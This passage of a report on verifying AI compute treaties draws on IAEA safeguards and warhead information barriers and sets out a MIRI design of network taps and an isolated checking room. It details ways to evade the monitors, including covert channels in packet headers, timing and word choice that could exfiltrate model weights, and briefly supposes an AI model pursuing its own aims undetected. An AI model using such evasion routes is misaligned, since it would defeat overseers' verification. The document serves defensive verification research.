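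Adding devices to existing servers would be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller, the part that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because it already handles the traffic between servers and can read the GPU's memory. Amazon fits its own controllers to NVIDIA's racks, so the chipmaker does not have to supply them. But a controller has access to less information than a processor built into the chip, and an owner could disconnect it more easily, so early versions would rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise accounting could require one sensor or network tap per AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

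## Inspection instruments in nuclear facilities

Nuclear inspectors have relied on locks, seals and cameras for decades. The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, leaves instruments for months or years in plants whose operators may want to deceive it. Weapons laboratories have worked on the harder problem of building an instrument that measures a secret warhead but shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

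### Instruments that report to Vienna

In 2023, the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, verified 26,000 seals and remotely monitored 165 facilities, about an eighth of the 1,367 facilities and other locations it lists. Inspectors still carried out 3,136 verifications on site that year, and the IAEA reports more than 3,000 for 2024. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), remote monitoring spares inspectors trips to collect data and gives early warning of a failing instrument.

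A camera in a store of spent fuel works roughly as follows.

1. It takes a picture at set intervals.
2. Electronics next to the image sensor sign the picture.
3. The camera encrypts the picture and stores it or sends it to the agency.
4. Software picks out the pictures in which something moved, and inspectors compare them with the operations the plant has reported.

The signing has to happen close to the sensor. If the signing chip sat in a separate box, the operator could feed last week's pictures of an undisturbed storage area into the cable between them and get valid signatures. The camera that the IAEA (2016) describes has three layers of cryptography, a housing that shows signs of tampering, and a protected core around the sensor. The operator's software does not handle the images before they are signed, so they are easier to trust than a cluster's logs. Someone could still hang a photograph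 in front of the lens. Cameras also cannot detect radiation, so the agency uses separate detectors for that.

The keys need protection too. One early type of remotely monitored seal used the same key to sign and check messages. Staff loaded the key by hand, so a copy existed outside the seal, and anyone who stole that copy could have forged messages. The agency has begun to install a newer type, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, at eight facilities in four states. "Asymmetric" refers to a pair of keys, one for signing and one for checking, so a state could not blame an alarm on a forger who had only the agency's checking key.

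### When the signal stops

If the connection fails, the instruments can keep recording on battery power and store the data until an inspector collects it, so a short outage need not leave a gap in the record. The IAEA puts the availability of its cameras, electronic seals and unattended detectors above 99.9 per cent, meaning fewer than one failure per thousand uses. It attributes this to spare components, modular design and preventive maintenance. In Ukraine, these systems have helped the agency keep track of nuclear material at plants that inspectors had trouble reaching.

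Good engineering does not help when a state refuses access. Iran began withholding camera recordings in February 2021 and said it would hand them over if the 2015 nuclear deal was restored, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. Signatures would let the IAEA check such recordings years later, but they could not make Iran release them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. The IAEA stopped all inspections in the country that month (IAEA, 2026). Its inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September.

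On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is weaker than an accusation, but it still has consequences. The agency's board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for non-compliance with its nuclear obligations, the first such referral in 20 years.

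Iran had told the agency earlier that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. It had also stressed in a letter that information about its programme must stay confidential. An AI treaty could face the same problem, since a register of data centres would also help an attacker choose targets. A state may therefore stop reporting for reasons other than cheating, but the verifier loses the record whatever the reason.

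### Sharing instruments with the operator

IAEA slides list the advantages and drawbacks of instruments that serve both the plant and the agency. Operators may find inspections less of a burden, and staff may receive less radiation. But an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or sees its readings, may find it easier to defeat. Outsiders may also doubt that the agency reached its conclusions independently.

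One remedy is to split the signal as close to the sensor as possible. A device on the cable makes a byte-for-byte copy of the data, protects it cryptographically and sends it to the inspectors, while the original continues to the operator. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, has developed such a device, and engineers have tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear site. The device does not protect against tampering with the sensor itself. The IAEA also warns that this protection may cost too much compared with installing its own instrument. A verifier who wanted to use a data centre's existing power meters would likewise have to choose between protecting their data and installing separate meters.

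### A green light for a secret object

If two states agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector needs to know that the object in a container is a warhead and not a dummy. Radiation measurements could help establish this, but could also reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier takes the measurement, applies an agreed test and displays only the result, for example as a green or red light. MacArthur (2001), describing a system designed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says the barrier must protect the classified readings and give the inspector, who cannot see them, confidence that the light reflects them.

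Some barriers test attributes, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine. That item must actually be genuine, because other dummies would match a template made from a dummy.

Brookhaven National Laboratory published an early design, called CIVET, in 1988 (Sastre, *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*). In the early 1990s the laboratory built a prototype with a single custom circuit board that could perform only a few functions (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*). Such a board has less room for a hidden function than a general-purpose computer. US government departments used CIVET on warheads and their components in exercises and demonstrations (*Building a dedicated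 information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*).

Sandia developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. It compares gamma-ray spectra, which show how many gamma rays an object gives off at each energy. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) describe a trusted processor that separates the classified data from the unclassified output.

1. The detector measures the reference warhead, and the processor's "red" side stores the spectrum as a template.
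2. The detector measures the object under inspection.
3. The red side compares the two spectra.
4. The "black" side passes only approved messages, such as match or no match, to the display.

Sandia has kept this split through two redesigns. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon et al., 2024) describes the latest one.

### A leak or a lie

The host fears that the device will leak the spectrum, which a hidden memory could store or small variations in the display's timing could partly encode. The inspector's concern is that the device will report a false result. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University says that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light" (Princeton Engineering (2019)). If the inspector builds the machine instead, the host has more reason to fear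 a leak.

Examining the device after the inspection would help the inspector but not the host. Once the device has measured a warhead, it may contain secret information about it, so the host will not let the inspector take the device home. Each side therefore has to check the device before the inspection, and then make sure the other cannot touch it until the measurement is over.

Joint work is one way to do this. Russian specialists from the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics studied the CIVET design with their Brookhaven colleagues. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reports that a Russian weapons laboratory evaluated Sandia's trusted processor and then developed its own. Such cooperation lets both sides agree on a design, but they still have to check that the finished device follows it.

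Random selection can provide some of that evidence. Suppose the host supplies 10 identical units, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and five others to take apart. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and the host has a 10 per cent chance that it does the measuring and escapes discovery. If the host has rigged five, the chance that one of them does the measuring and none is discovered falls to 0.4 per cent. The host can apply the same method to units that the inspector supplies. These figures assume that anyone who opens a rigged unit will recognize the hidden function, which is doubtful for a modification inside a modern chip. Random selection does not help if all 10 units contain a flaw that nobody can recognize.

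TRIS was carefully designed but still had gaps. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) point out in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the component that sorted gamma rays by energy sat outside the protected enclosure, so someone who tampered with it could have sent false data to an uncompromised processor. One programmable chip also contained data that the software checks did not cover, much like the settings file that the measurement missed in WhatsApp's service. A newer proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, would supply the hardware and firmware separately, which should make it harder to plant a function that needs both.

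*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The chip has only about 3,500 transistors, and its 8-micron features are large enough to examine under an optical microscope. Its designers did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to build in a backdoor for that purpose. Old chips still need some protection, since someone could replace one with a modern imitation or tamper with the parts around it.

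Kütt and Glaser judge that it has proved difficult to show that there are no hidden switches or side channels, and add that almost 30 years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Padilla, in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, also treats the electronic barrier as the main difficulty, because it must protect the host's secrets and both sides must be able to authenticate it. The detectors are less of a problem, since many ways of measuring gamma rays and neutrons already exist.

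### Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads

Physicists have tried to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. A method developed at Princeton is a physical version of the zero-knowledge proofs used in computing. According to GlobalSpec, the host preloads the detectors with the complement of the reading expected from a real warhead.

Let nᵢ be the number of counts that a real warhead produces in detector i, and N a total that both sides have agreed. The host preloads N − nᵢ counts. If the object under inspection then adds n′ᵢ, the detector shows

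(N − nᵢ) + n′ᵢ = N + (n′ᵢ − nᵢ).

If the object matches, every detector shows N plus random noise, and the inspector learns nothing about nᵢ. If the object is a dummy, or a real warhead placed at the wrong angle, some readings differ from N by more than the noise. For a real warhead, those differences could reveal something about its design, so the host has to position it carefully.

The method's weak point, according to GlobalSpec, is that the inspector may not examine the preloaded counts. A host with a dummy warhead could therefore preload the complement of the dummy's counts. To counter this, the host can prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector can toss a coin to decide which set is used on the reference warhead and which on the object under inspection. A set prepared to suit a dummy then has a one-in-two chance of being used on the real warhead, which would expose the fraud.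 After five rounds with fresh detectors, the host would have about a 3 per cent chance of going uncaught.

Sandia's system, CONFIDANTE, needs no preloading. It places the reference and the object on either side of a rotating mask, with a detector in the middle. Whenever the mask blocks radiation from one part of the reference, it admits radiation from the same part of the object, so two identical items produce a steady count. According to R&D World, the inspector can make the measurement in real time without access to sensitive design data. This eases both fears, because the detector never receives the secret and so cannot leak it, and the host has less reason to keep the inspector away from the equipment.

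### How a cluster differs from a warhead

A radiation detector has one task for the life of a treaty, so engineers can fix its design and list every message it may display. But an AI cluster's owner loads new code every day. The verifier's equipment has to interpret jobs that nobody had written when the two sides approved it, and each update to that equipment could add hidden functions. Nuclear researchers have begun to accept some of this risk too. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes a barrier that states could adapt to different inspections.

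Simple electronics are also much less useful for inspecting AI clusters. A 6502 processor can compare two spectra, but it could not re-run part of a training job. An H100 might be able to, but it has more than 20 million times as many transistors, far too many for inspectors to check one by one.

A leak from an AI cluster would also do more harm. A stolen radiation spectrum gives clues about a warhead, but the thief would still need plutonium and a factory. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run the model. Copying also leaves the original in place, so seals and inventories would not reveal the theft.

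Removing spent fuel from a store takes a crane and is slow enough that the IAEA can detect suspicious activity with only occasional photographs. An AI cluster, however, can change jobs between two photographs with no visible change. If the cameras at a nuclear site fail for a time, inspectors can return and measure the uranium again, provided the state lets them in. A cluster's past operations leave no comparable stock to measure, so a gap in its record may be permanent.

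The IAEA also works on a smaller scale. In mid-2025 its register listed about 55,600 pieces of equipment, including items at its headquarters. Together they had cost more than €259 million, or roughly €4,700 each. At that price, a million sensors for AI chips would cost about €4.7 billion. A MIRI design that borrows from nuclear inspection moves the analysis to an isolated facility, so each device in the cluster has less to do.

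## Network taps and an isolated checking facility: the MIRI design

The most complete design for two rival states is in Cankaya's 2026 working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It does not need any chip that both states trust. It divides the work between network taps, which are simple devices on the cluster's cables, and an isolated room on the prover's site. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves the cluster, and computers in the room later examine a small random sample of the hashed data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in detail. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya circulated the working paper as a draft for experts to correct.

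The design assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its companies to break the rules in secret. It also assumes that the verifier, another government and its companies, wants to steal model weights and customers' data.

Cankaya considers rules more specific than a limit on training, such as lists of approved models and forbidden uses. The total number of training operations gives little evidence of whether such rules are followed, so the system has to capture evidence of every model run. The hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya argues that a system able to detect this could also detect unapproved models and secret training.

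### One request, from tap to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a model on the cluster to translate a letter in November, and the verifier checks the record in December.

1. The request enters a group of servers over a tapped cable, and the translation leaves over the same cable. The tap receives both as part of one stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers, remote logins and other customers' requests.
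2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets, the small parcels in which networks carry data. It does not interpret the contents.
3. The hashes leave the tap on an optical fibre. A splitter gives the prover and the verifier a copy each, and both note the time of arrival.
4. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The prover stores the plain data and writes a manifest, a list that matches hashes to requests.
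6. In December the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one from the letter, and sends them into the isolated room over a one-way link.
7. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings for running the model again.
8. Each side's computer hashes the data, compares the result with the challenged hashes and reassembles the letter and its translation.
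9. Each computer runs the model on the letter again and checks that the translation is the same.
10. Each computer applies the agreed rules, for example by checking that the model is on the approved list.
11. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room and both sides receive it.

If the check finds no violation, the verdict can contain only the challenged hashes. If it finds one, the verdict can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

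The check can also stop early. If the prover cannot produce data that match a challenged hash, it fails outright. If the second translation differs from the first, the prover may have given false settings, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the workload may have differed from the one declared. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room. A mismatch between the translations or between the computers leads to an investigation.

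The tap adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message that nobody could check. The manifest is only the prover's claim, but a false label gains the prover nothing, since the computers in the room compare it with the data. Without a manifest, the verifier would receive hashes of data that starts and ends at arbitrary points within files, and would have to challenge long stretches to be sure of getting a complete file.

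The hashes commit the prover to the November records, so the verifier can recheck them years later with better software, as long as the prover still has to keep the data. Cankaya points out that a cheater would therefore have to anticipate which tricks future software could detect.

Customers' requests usually reach a data centre encrypted, so Cankaya and colleagues place the tap behind the gateway that decrypts them. If the prover also encrypts its internal links, the tap hashes the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the keys for use in the room. Confidential computing could interfere with this. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that keys that exist only inside a TEE may be inaccessible even to the machine's owner.

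### Glass instead of shared chips

Cankaya advises the field to stop looking for a processor that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Because this added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* on the online forum LessWrong replied that testing the chip's random numbers would have exposed this particular attack, but accepted the broader point about attackers' creativity.

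In the MIRI design, each side relies only on its own processors and checks what the other side's processors send. Both sides must also rely on a few optical parts, which contain no logic.

An optical splitter copies a signal without electronics. Grozdanovic's *Optical Splitters* describes how early makers twisted glass fibres together and melted them, so that light from one fibre divided between two. An inspector can examine such a joint under a microscope. But these splitters worked in both directions, so a splitter alone does not stop a signal from travelling back.

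The design uses one-way links, each with a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other. An optical isolator between them blocks light in the reverse direction. The prover can also attach splitters on both sides of the isolator to detect light going the wrong way. The verifier can send challenges into the room over such a link but cannot draw data out through it.

Comparing outputs protects the prover from the verifier's tap, which handles all the prover's secrets. The prover can compute the hashes itself, so it knows every bit the tap should send.

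Correct bits could still carry a hidden message in the pauses between them or in small changes to the light's wavelength. The prover's equipment therefore converts the tap's light into an electrical signal and resends it as new light, in batches or at random times. The prover could alter the hashes in the process, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

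| Part | Who relies on it | How the parties guard against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Verifier | The prover recomputes the hashes |
| Re-sending equipment | Prover | The verifier compares the new signal with the original |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Either side can send samples to a laboratory |
| Computers in the room | Each side relies on its own | No verdict leaves unless they agree |

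The cluster's own traffic needs similar treatment, because the prover could use it to signal to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues add an "active warden" to the tap. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also overwrites parts of each packet's header, which the network uses to deliver the packet. For example, a server opening a connection picks a port number from about 28,000 options, and that choice alone could carry almost 15 bits of hidden information.

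The warden cannot simply use a fixed number, because predictable headers help hackers take over connections. It needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side's device commits to a number, and both reveal their numbers only after both have committed. If the prover's number is a and the verifier's is b, the warden uses

r = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If either number is random, so is r. The devices prepare these values in bulk, so packets do not have to wait for them.

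The prover must also prevent the verifier from guessing the text behind a hash. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, and chat services often send tokens one at a time. If the tap hashed each token separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 in advance and read the conversation from a lookup table. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip, running for a month, could recover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens. They suggest sending at least 10 tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

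### What each side can inspect

Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state in the near future, so people and sensors have to watch the equipment constantly. They monitor who enters the data centre and which devices those people touch, as well as the taps' cables and the outside of the building.

A tap is useless if the prover can reach its servers some other way. The verifier therefore installs sensors to detect unusual radio signals and sounds, which can send out only an alarm. Shielded enclosures, power-line filters and deliberate radio noise would further limit the signals that can escape.

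Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts, sensors and any seals, and check the origin of randomly chosen computing devices. The optical parts should be replaceable while the system runs, so that either side can demand one for laboratory examination at very short notice.

Neither side trusts chips made by the other, no matter how often inspectors examine them. Each side also distrusts software unless it wrote the code domestically or can prove mathematically that the code does what it should.

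Inspectors are a risk to the prover as well, because a verifier could recruit them as spies. Cankaya suggests that the prover insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

### Three computers in an isolated room

The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Their only outside connections are the controlled links. Splitters feed the same data to every cluster, and nothing leaves until their outputs match. Information barriers for warheads worked on a similar principle, but these clusters have to run large AI models and new inspection software.

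The comparison protects the parties only if the clusters do not share a weakness, so Cankaya wants separate suppliers and as little common code as possible. The outputs must also be very short, to leave little room for hidden messages. Rowstron's auditor, which is limited to four answers, is one program that could run there.

Running a frontier model again takes GPUs, which are too complicated for even one side to secure fully. Each side would therefore use a simple computer, the instructor, to manage an untrusted GPU, the executor. The instructor gives the GPU the letter but withholds the recorded translation, so a sabotaged GPU cannot copy it. The instructor then compares the GPU's translation with the recorded one. However, the prover supplies the inputs, so if it had also sabotaged the verifier's GPU, it might hide the expected answer in the text of a request.

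Secrecy matters more in the checking room than in the rest of the data centre. A leak of a few bits from the cluster would rarely help the prover run anything useful in secret. But in the room, the verifier's own programmable computers handle the prover's weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could do harm. The room may need only three racks, which makes it practical to guard strictly.

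Whether each data centre should have its own room is still undecided. Separate rooms keep all secret data on site, but each is another place where something can leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its data out of the building.

### How many records to check

The verifier can check only a small part of the traffic. Suppose a share p of the records is false and the verifier picks n of them at random. Each pick misses the false records with a chance of 1 − p, so all n miss them with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is

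P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,000 checks are enough for a cluster of any size.

| Checks | Chance of catching a false share of 1% | Chance of catching a false share of 0.1% | False share ruled out with 95% confidence |
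|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

These figures from Cankaya assume that every check of a false record reveals that it is false. If a check detects a false record only half the time, and 0.1 per cent of records are false, the chance that the 3,000 checks catch at least one falls from 95 per cent to 78. If the prover cheats in a way the software never detects, even a million checks will not help.

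The formula also applies to a share of the records, whereas the two governments' limit is a fixed amount of computation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations uses the equivalent of 28 hours on 10,000 GPUs, or 83 minutes on 200,000 GPUs. If the share of records that are false equals the hidden run's share of capacity, the verifier needs about 2.6 checks a day in the smaller cluster to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the run, and about 52 a day in the larger one. The prover gains nothing by spreading the run over more months, because the verifier makes more checks in that time. Both rates are low enough that the quality of each check matters far more than the number of checks.

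Cankaya relies on deterrence as well as detection. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell describe a "covert adversary", who cheats only if the risk of exposure is acceptable. If q is the chance of getting caught, L the loss that would follow and G the gain from cheating, cheating does not pay when

q · L > G.

The verifier needs to catch such an opponent only once. But a state can rehearse its attack in secret on a copy of the system and wait until the attack works reliably. A state that expects a decisive military advantage may also consider G larger than any penalty.

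### Malfunction or cheating

Deliberate cheating, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory and a mistake in the checking software can all produce the same mismatch, so the verifier cannot tell from a failed check alone what caused it. If the verifier excuses mismatches as technical faults, a cheater can blame the equipment, but if it treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement. Even if only one honest record in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, 3,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days.

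Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two sides would also agree on a procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage, until they can tell whether error or malice caused the fault. The draft does not set out the stages, because Cankaya considers them partly a political question.

Readers on LessWrong focused on this gap. One reader, Fowler, expected AI inspectors to flag so many innocent records that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to disregard the flags. Another argued that a cheater would not need to avoid the samples if it kept its violations within the normal rate of error, because the verifier would learn from false alarms to ignore anomalies. The same reader disagreed that this was mainly a political matter, because the detector's error rate limits what any investigation can establish.

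The objection is strongest for rules that need judgement, such as a ban on covert influence campaigns. A missing record or a wrong hash is much harder to dispute. Re-running a workload and counting its operations are also fairly exact, so the two governments would have fewer disputes over a training limit than over forbidden uses. Repeating a check would resolve a random fault in the room, but not one in the original computation.

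Faults can also leak secrets. The verifier could program its computer to disagree whenever the data contain a certain fact, and the missing verdict would then reveal one bit. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating.

### Where the verifier is

Cankaya acknowledges not having settled what "the verifier" is physically, including where it would receive hashes and verdicts and send challenges. One suggestion is an outpost for the verifier inside or near the prover's facility. Inspectors could then watch the entire cable, but the outpost would be on the rival's territory, where the rival could close it. A verifier in its own country's capital would be safe from closure, but nobody could guard the thousands of kilometres of cable leading to it.

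The tap signs its hashes, so the prover cannot forge them, but the prover could withhold some. Cankaya suggests that the taps also sign a running summary of all hashes so far, using a structure related to the Merkle tree, so that the verifier could detect a missing hash. If the hashes stopped entirely, the verifier would have to treat that as an alarm, and it might still be left without its records, as the IAEA was in Iran.

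The draft leaves other practical questions open. The verifier's equipment needs electricity from the prover's building, and both sides have to be present when technicians install it. When the two sides' processors give different results, the alarm needs a channel that neither state can block.

One reader on LessWrong worried that the prover would control the sampling, the grouping of packets, the tolerance for faults and the manifest. The design addresses much of this concern because the verifier picks the samples, the two sides agree on the packet groups and the tolerance, and the computers in the room check the manifest.

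### Costs and existing parts

Cankaya thinks that governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Taps on the cables to the outside world should cost far less than that. A unit of 256 H100 GPUs sends out less than one gigabit per second, according to the research note on *Secure Network Taps*, so a site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, the note allows for 100 times as much. Handling that would take 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. That is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that one large cluster, xAI's Colossus 1, is thought to have cost.

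Storage costs more. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs at full load would send out 1,260 petabytes a year if each token travelled in its own 200-byte wrapper. At early 2026 prices, the disks to store this would cost the prover about €22.5 million, which is under 1 per cent of the price of the data centre. Sending several tokens in one wrapper and compressing the data would greatly reduce this cost.

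These estimates cover only parts. They leave out the three clusters in the room, the guards, the shielding, and the income the prover loses when a tap fails. Cankaya's note estimates that a single 256-GPU unit brings in about $100,000 a day in revenue, so the taps would have to be at least as reliable as the network around them.

Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 programmable devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and regulators depend on such records to catch traders who have strong reasons to hide what they do. Infodas, a German company, sells a network card approved for secret NATO communications. Its makers configure the card's circuits only after the factory has produced the chip, so an attacker at the factory cannot know what to sabotage. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden that handles 100 gigabits per second, but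 it runs on a reprogrammed commercial switch and is designed for an owner who trusts it.

Nobody has yet built a warden with fixed circuits, or the complete tap that Cankaya and colleagues describe. They expect a demonstration with one AI server, one tap and one checking server to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They expect larger versions mostly to need more of the same components. This seems plausible for the electronics, but a demonstration this small would reveal little about guarding a real data centre against a state.

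Few people are working on the design. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The roughly 40 attendees largely agreed on declared workloads, add-on devices and a checking cluster with tightly limited output. They also found that China has essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification. That is a serious gap, because the design requires each side to build its own trusted computers and examine the other's proposals.

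### Training runs and multiple sites

The design suits a service that answers requests better than training. For a service, a boundary can enclose a few hundred GPUs, and the heavy traffic among them never crosses a tap. A training run may use the whole cluster, so the boundary would have to enclose all of it. The alternative is to tap the links inside. Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical links between GPUs would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the price of the data centre, and that the taps could capture only random samples. Splitters do not work on the copper cables inside racks such as NVIDIA's NVL72, so reading their traffic would require the manufacturers' cooperation.

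Cankaya and colleagues aim to keep the results of secret work from leaving the cluster. A tap on the outer boundary would not stop the prover from training a model above the limit in November, but the prover could not copy that model to another site without creating traffic it would have to explain. If it used the model inside the cluster, the answers would not match those of the declared model. To detect the training itself, the verifier would also have to account for the cluster's GPU-hours.

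Fowler asked on LessWrong whether the scheme would forbid training across several data centres, and suggested matching the hashes leaving one monitored site with those arriving at another. Cankaya called this a tricky case, because the links carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to protect. The verifier could tap random links at unpredictable times, but Cankaya expects clusters to grow so large that developers will not need to combine them. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed the opposite when they judged what states could verify. Relying on Cankaya's expectation is risky, because a prover that wants to escape inspection would have a reason to spread its training across sites.

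Another reader objected that the system does not cover undeclared data centres, so the two states would also need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed but left the problem out of the design, considering it more political than technical.

Another objection was that the design assumes its opponents are people who fear getting caught, while the threat of penalties might not deter an AI model. If a model pursued its own aims through permitted channels, its traffic would still hash correctly, and rerunning the computation would give the same result. Only the inspection software in the room would have a chance of detecting this.

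### Messages hidden in the answers

The prover can also hide data in the model's answers. A language model can often continue a sentence in several ways. If the computers in the room accept small differences between the original answer and the repeated one, the prover can choose among the accepted versions to spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that comes to

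0.1 · 2,000 · 200,000 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which the cluster runs at full load and the prover controls every answer. By comparison, a prover that faked hardware failures and chose the moment at which each answer broke off could send only about 1,000 bits a day without exceeding the normal failure rate.

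The gap would close if the computers in the room could reproduce every answer exactly. One critic on LessWrong expected this requirement to slow honest work across the whole cluster, because one unpredictable component is enough to change the result. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for answering requests but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it.

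## Re-running computations and zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier can check a reported computation by having a computer repeat it, as the MIRI design does in an isolated room, or by asking the prover for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the result is correct. Repeating the work takes about as much computing as the original run, but the model and data have to go to a place both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover keep them on its own machines but takes far more computing.

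### Why the same model gives different numbers

AI chips calculate with rounded fractions, called floating-point numbers, and the total of several such numbers depends on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 in turn. In the second, the two small numbers add up to 0.8, so the total rounds up to 101.

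A language model adds up thousands of products to get each of its internal numbers, and a GPU splits every sum among circuits that work in parallel. The order of the additions can slightly change the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces what sets that order. The chip's wiring, which differs between GPU generations, fixes it for the smallest groups of numbers. Software sets the rest, depending on its version and the size of the job. That size depends partly on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size), so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Most of these differences are harmless. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can determine which one the model picks, and that choice affects all the later text.

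### Tolerating the differences or reproducing them

*DiFR* (2025) accepts small differences and tests them statistically. The provider and the verifier first agree on the model, the number format, the sampling settings and the seed of the random-number generator. Because the seed is fixed, the provider can't blame an unexpected word on random sampling. The verifier runs the model over each prompt and its recorded answer, and calculates how far the answer departs from what the model should have produced. It must then decide whether the difference is ordinary rounding noise or a deviation such as a different model or coarser weights.

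The verifier must set a threshold for that decision. A strict threshold leads the verifier to accuse honest provers, while a loose one lets a dishonest prover deviate somewhat without being caught. Cankaya notes that statistical tests can limit how much information a prover hides in its choice of words, but cannot eliminate it.

Cankaya's alternative is to reproduce the rounding errors exactly. The experiments used unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running models. They tested models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. When the hardware type, software and settings were the same, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different cards in different companies' data centres. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose results varied because one routine let parallel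 circuits add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Switching to another routine removed the variation.

To make an exact check possible, the prover has to record:

- the type of GPU
- the versions of the inference program and its libraries
- the weights and their number format
- how it divided the model among several GPUs
- the batch size at each step
- the prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed.

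Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per pass through the model. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable inference, shows how strict the other entries have to be. It tells operators to fix the exact driver version, identify software images by their hashes and turn off automatic tuning. The check then compares two strings of bytes, and an honest prover should fail it only if its records are wrong or its hardware makes an error.

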